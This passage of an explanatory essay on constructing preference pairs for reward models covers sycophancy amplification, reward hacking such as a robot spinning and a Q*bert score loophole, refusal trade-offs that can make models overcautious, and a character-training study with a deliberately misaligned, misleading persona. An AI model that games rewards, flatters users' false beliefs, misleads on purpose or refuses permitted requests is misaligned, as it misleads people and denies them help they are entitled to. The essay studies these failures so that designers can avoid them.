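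Rewriting an answer twice also tests whether the edits change only the intended quality. If a model makes an answer more negative and then positive again, a reward model should score the final version like the original. On a set of chatbot answers, Reber and colleagues found that the scores shifted, so the edits had changed more than sentiment.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses 50 pairs of answers and has GPT-5-mini add or remove one feature. It compares edits guided by evidence from the answer with edits made from plain instructions and with random edits. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini then rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it changes the feature and leaves the rest alone. These ratings can catch clumsy edits, but GPT-5-mini is rating its own work, and a judge may miss traces of editing that a reward model can learn from thousands of pairs.

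Programs leave fewer such traces. DynaCF, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes surface features with fixed rules instead of letting a language model edit freely. It keeps only versions close to the original, and in mathematics and code the numbers have to stay the same. But this method can change only the features someone has written a rule for.

### Measuring how well an answer fits its prompt

A designer can also keep the pairs unchanged and change how the reward model learns from them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as a mixture of what the prompt asked for and habits unrelated to it. Its method, CARP, estimates the first part by trying to recover the prompt from the answer.

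They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. A simple linear decoder learned to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of each answer. Style varies between writers but the request doesn't, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. Its squared error s is small when the answer fits the prompt. CARP trains the reward model with

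−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + κ(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the errors for the chosen and the rejected answer and κ sets their influence. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and the reward model has to separate the scores further. If it fits worse, the pair has less influence, because something other than relevance may explain the label.

The decoder scored an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 cases, but it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 48.7%, about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds something human labels don't contain. It also means the score can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one on the same topic, so it would do little for pairs with planted errors.

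With Gemma-2-9B-it, CARP raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, while RRM reached 85.93% on the same data. That lead is small for a test of about 3,000 pairs, especially since Lu and colleagues report the result for the best-performing value of κ. With the 2B model, RRM scored higher, at 75.51% to CARP's 74.54%. RRM lost almost nine points on safety with the 9B model, as might be expected if it learned to prefer on-topic answers to borrowed refusals. CARP lost 1.5 points there for a similar reason, since a refusal reveals little about the request. The researchers therefore switch off the extra term for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

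*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes a similar separation inside the reward model. In tests with artificial length and flattery cues, it reports better robustness than methods that need the artifact specified in advance.

### The judge returns

Crome's edits require much of the judging that constructed labels were meant to avoid. For each original pair, Crome uses one language model call to name the attributes, five to list what affects them, ten to write rewrites and ten to check them. That makes 26 calls per pair, or about 1.6 million for UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs, compared with one call per pair for a judged label.

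The rewriting model also determines what counts as quality. Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as typical spurious features, but format and conciseness are among the five quality attributes in the global warming example. That is reasonable when a user asks for a table, but it means the model has to separate quality attributes from spurious features again for every prompt.

Checking each rewrite is easier than making an overall comparison, because it only requires deciding whether one named attribute changed and the others didn't. But the check can still miss a lot. In the same example, the answer degraded for clarity passed even though it leaves out how greenhouse gases cause warming, which Crome had also listed under completeness. In total, nine of the ten rewrites passed.

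Crome then drops the pairs that a plain reward model ranks correctly and confidently. This saves training time but tends to keep pairs with false labels, because the plain model often ranks those pairs the other way. About 2.5 of every 11 new pairs remain after checking and filtering. If 5% of the new pairs had false labels and all of those survived, they would make up 22% of the remaining pairs.

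Zangooei and colleagues use a stricter audit, in which an edit has to reverse the answer's yes-or-no label. A slightly worse answer may still meet the criterion, so an ordinary degradation doesn't show a judge where answers start to fail it. Their auditor is a different model from the one being trained, because earlier work found that checks are most reliable that way. When a rewrite fails the audit, the method tries again up to a set limit, and each attempt gives a faulty rewrite another chance to pass.

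## Which values a degraded example can convey

Even if a designer removes every artifact, so that the two answers in each pair differ only in the intended quality, the pairs can still convey the wrong values. The designer may have degraded something unimportant, or started from an answer that shouldn't have been preferred.

### Flaws that both answers share

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is easy to see from the Moon, then asks how long it would take to walk 8,850 km of it at 25 km a day. The stored answer agrees about the Moon and gives the correct time, 354 days. The designer changes 354 to 534 and labels the original as better. The label is correct, but both answers are sycophantic because they agree with the user's false claim.

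Both answers open with the same agreement, so the pair doesn't change the weight a reward model gives it, and in DPO it cancels with the rest of the shared opening. Training on this pair therefore doesn't make a sycophantic model less sycophantic. Shuffling the sentences in a collection of stories likewise doesn't teach a model to avoid a stereotype that runs through them, because the stereotype stays in both versions.

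Some developers add a loss term to DPO that raises the probability of the chosen answer. That term is a form of imitation, so it also trains the model to copy the agreement.

A degradation can also remove a flaw by accident, for example when truncation cuts off a closing compliment. Training then rewards the flaw.

Even a weight of zero doesn't keep sycophancy at its old level. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the prompt reveals, and tracks how its average changes as training optimizes a reward. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the change is easy to calculate. Let g be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other. Then

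dE(g) / d(1/β) = Cov(g, r),

where E(g) is the share of sycophantic answers and Cov is the covariance over the policy's own answers. Sycophancy therefore increases whenever sycophantic answers tend to earn more reward, for whatever reason.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are warm, and it agrees with false claims in 40% of its warm answers and 20% of the others, so 30% of all its answers are sycophantic. A designer then adds a reward of 0.2 points for warmth, using pairs in which both answers treat the false claim in the same way. With β at 0.1, 88% of the best policy's answers are warm and 38% are sycophantic.

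Deleting the worst pairs may not fix this. When Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of Olmo 3's preference data, sycophancy grew with the number of pairs and reached the full dataset's level only with at least 75,000 pairs. They could therefore have removed over 70% of the data at random without reducing sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the data and that simple filtering won't remove it.

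Judged labels can at least distinguish warranted agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences in validation often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Values without an exchange rate

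Pairs can teach a model two values without teaching it how to weigh them. Suppose a designer makes some good answers harmful and others useless, and a reward model scores answers by

r = a · harmlessness + b · helpfulness.

Any positive weights a and b fit all the labels, as with laps and crashes in the racing game. But the ratio of a to b determines whether a model explains which household cleaners are dangerous to mix or refuses because someone might misuse the answer.

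A pair provides information about the relative weight of safety and helpfulness only if one answer is safer and the other is more helpful. Designers have a reason to avoid such pairs, because the method assumes that each degradation changes only one quality, and these answers differ in two. The better a degradation isolates one value, the less information the pair provides about how to trade that value off against others.

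Training still produces some ratio between the weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, which depends on how many pairs of each kind the designer made. If 80% of the pairs have a harmful rejected answer and 20% have a useless one, the first training step gives harmlessness a weight of 0.4 and helpfulness a weight of 0.1. Suppose refusing a borderline request gains 0.2 in harmlessness and loses 0.5 in helpfulness. Refusing then scores 0.03 higher than answering. With equal numbers of both kinds, both weights are 0.25, and refusing scores 0.075 lower.

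The ratio also changes during training. In the 80–20 case, when the weight on harmlessness reaches 4.3, the weight on helpfulness is 2.9, and answering now scores higher than refusing. Whether the model refuses too much depends on the mix of pairs and on when training stops, and the designer may have chosen both for unrelated reasons.

People who compare a safe answer with a helpful one do indicate how much they value safety relative to helpfulness, though perhaps inaccurately. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates people who must choose even when their own values conflict. If they decide by their most important values first, the model learning from their choices gives their largest priorities too much weight. If they choose at random, the model's estimates are noisy but unbiased.

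### Values without a stopping point

A label that ranks a careful answer above a reckless one doesn't show how much care is enough. A reward that always rises with caution is consistent with that label, but it gives its highest score to a model that refuses every request, including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

A designer can show where more caution stops being better by degrading the same answer twice, once to make it reckless and once to make it overcautious. Let x be the amount of caution, with the original at x₀ and the two versions at x₀ − d and x₀ + d. A score that is linear in x can't satisfy both labels, and their effects on its weight cancel. A score with a peak at c, such as −(x − c)², satisfies both if c is less than d/2 from x₀. Smaller edits locate the peak more precisely, but their labels are more likely to be wrong. The method also assumes that the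 original has about the right amount of caution, which can't be checked from the pairs.

Tien and colleagues found a missing stopping point in a simulated robot that feeds a person. They made trajectories for three tasks by adding noise to an expert policy, then labelled 52,326 pairs per task using the true reward, so every label was correct. The table compares results for agents trained on the learned and true rewards, averaged over three runs.

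| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the person's head. Rollouts in which the spoon went past the mouth would have contradicted this reward, but the noisy expert produced few of them.

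In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and spinning was far faster than any useful movement. The learned reward scored the spinning policy at 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward at 3.4. Penalizing the agent for leaving familiar situations made performance even worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

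A reward model also needs to observe what the labels depend on. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. A text reward model has a similar problem if the labels depend on whether a cited source exists and the model can't look up the source.

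These robots mostly failed at their tasks, but an agent can also pursue the wrong goal competently. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

### High scores and intentions

A high score is evidence of a good reward only if the score measures what the demonstrator wanted. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The demonstrator in Brown and colleagues' experiment averaged 770 points, and D-REX scored 22,543.8 by exploiting a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points.

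By the benchmark's definition this is a success, because the demonstrator was an agent partly trained to maximise the score. If a person had played the same games to show how to clear the pyramid, the noisy rollouts, their labels and the learned reward would have been the same, but the trained agent would not have learned what the person was trying to show. An agent trained on a plain survival bonus, which contains no information about the demonstrator, scored 17,073.75.

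Brown and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen affected the learned reward. In Q\*bert these were mainly the stairs, but the researchers found the pattern hard to interpret, so it remained unclear what the reward had captured. D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration in the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q\*bert.

D-REX's extra label, which ranks inaction below random play, is a value judgement too. It is sensible in a game, where random moves sometimes score and mistakes do little harm. For a surgical robot, it would rank moving at random above holding still. Brown and colleagues leave such risky settings for future work.

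A refusal is a language model's nearest equivalent of inaction. If a designer always treats refusals as degraded answers, the model learns to help with dangerous requests as well as ordinary ones, so the label has to depend on the request.

### What counts as a mistake

Behaviour alone doesn't show which actions were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour with all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any reward, some planner produces exactly this policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always behaves as π does.

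In one example, Alice has strong cards in a poker hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has a better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but combined with different beliefs about who has the better hand, they lead to the same move.

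Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and merely behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, so each action they take earns 1 and any other action earns 0.
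- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about as simple. These results depend on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and the argument that realistic explanations are more complicated is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

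A constructed label supplies such an assumption, because the designer treats a particular change as a mistake. Noise injection shows how far this goes. Take a deterministic policy and runs of T steps. If every action that matches the policy earns 1, a run at noise level ε earns on average

T(1 − ε + ε/|A|).

If the reward is one point for each step that matches the demonstrator's action, the expected total over 1,000 steps with four possible actions is 1,000 without noise and 625 at ε = 0.5. The total falls as noise increases, so this reward fits the ranking, and the labels cannot rule out that everything the demonstrator did was right. They do rule out a reward of zero, which makes all runs equal, and the reversed reward, which ranks them backwards.

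D-REX makes it harder for the reward to penalize every departure from the demonstration, because its reward depends on the situation and not directly on the action. Including pairs in which a departure is preferred, such as an improved answer ranked above the original, counters that penalty more directly.

How a good example is degraded can determine which value a model learns from the pair. For example, if the chosen response is a review that politely tells a writer that a chapter doesn't work, a rejected version that praises the chapter teaches the model honesty, while one that adds insults teaches it tact.

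### Writing the values down

Constructed labels can convey a broad set of values when the designer states them explicitly. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions, each a list of about ten first-person statements of character. They had GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than the one being trained, answer a set of prompts while following the constitution, and used its answers as the chosen ones. The rejected answers came from the model being trained, which answered the same prompts without the constitution.

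After DPO on these pairs, Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned each model in a second stage on its own descriptions of its character and on conversations with itself. They trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on each of 11 personas. One persona puts the flourishing of humanity first, while others are loving, sycophantic or deliberately misaligned.

To measure the change, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen, and had a judge identify the trait from the answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also chose opposing traits less often, although the constitutions describe only the desired ones.

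Another test had the trained model continue an ordinary answer from the untrained one, then measured how well a classifier could recognise the persona. The F1 scores for the three models were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. The pairs conveyed much of the character, and the second stage made it more consistent.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the preference labels, because the chosen and rejected answers came from different models and the training loss included a term for imitating the chosen answers. GLM 4.5 Air also judged the traits, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based evaluation may introduce bias and circularity.

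The method conveyed bad values as readily as good ones. With the misaligned constitution, which calls for plausible but misleading advice, Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 45.9 to 34.1.

The flourishing constitution describes a candid assistant that tells hard truths. More surprisingly, training on it lowered Qwen's score on the same test from 54.7 to 47.9 and Llama's from 45.9 to 42.9, while Gemma's barely changed. This fits Maiya and colleagues' description of character training as changing the manner of answers more than their content. A designer who uses this training to make a model more truthful may therefore only make it sound more candid.

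### Safety after delta learning

In delta learning, nobody writes the values down, so the pairs convey whatever differs between the two models. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests on their student models, three of how often a model refuses unsafe requests and three of how well it resists prompts designed to trick it into complying. The table shows the averages. The second column is the larger teacher's resistance score minus the smaller teacher's.

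| Training pairs | Teachers' resistance gap | Student's refusals | Student's resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | +6.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | +4.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | −13.5 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Refusals hardly changed, and there was little room for improvement. Resistance fell in every case, most of all with the Qwen 3B pairs, whose larger teacher was the easier one to trick. These pairs also gave the best results on general benchmarks, so a designer who looked only at those results would have chosen the least safe student.

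The larger Llama resisted tricks better than the smaller one, yet its pairs lowered the student's resistance by 8.1 points, so the direction of the gap doesn't explain everything. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which all the datasets share, didn't bring out useful differences in safety. A model can't show better resistance on a prompt that doesn't try to trick it. Constructed labels weren't the main problem, since the judged Tülu 3 data did more harm than two of the three constructed datasets.

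### When the labels track values

The calculation for sycophancy also gives a condition for training to improve what the designer cares about. Let V be the full value of an answer to the designer, with every quality counted. Then

dE(V) / d(1/β) = Cov(V, r),

so optimizing the reward helps as long as better answers tend to earn more of it.

Write V = v · φ and r = w · φ, where v contains the designer's weights and w the learned ones. If the features vary independently and by the same amount in the model's answers, the covariance is positive exactly when v · w is. After the first training step, w is half the average difference Δ between chosen and rejected answers. The condition becomes

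v · (average Δ) > 0.

The chosen answers have to be better than the degraded ones on average across everything the designer values, not only the quality the degradation targets. The average difference in value is zero if the degradation affects nothing the designer values, and it can be negative if the degradation often removes dangerous advice from the chosen answers.

When features are correlated, training on correct labels can still make answers worse. In the example with warm answers, warmth has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance with sycophancy of 0.05. Suppose warmth adds 1 to an answer's value and sycophancy subtracts s. Rewarding warmth then changes the average value in proportion to 0.25 − 0.05s. If s exceeds 5, training makes the answers worse overall, although every label is correct. Adding pairs in which both answers are equally warm and the chosen one corrects the false claim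 would give sycophancy a negative weight.

The covariance also changes during training, as it did when the reaching robot learned to spin. A designer can check for this by having people rate samples of the current model's answers, and can stop training when higher rewards no longer go with higher ratings. With 400 answers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.05. The raters must judge the whole answer, because someone who checked only the arithmetic about the Great Wall would miss the false claim about the Moon.
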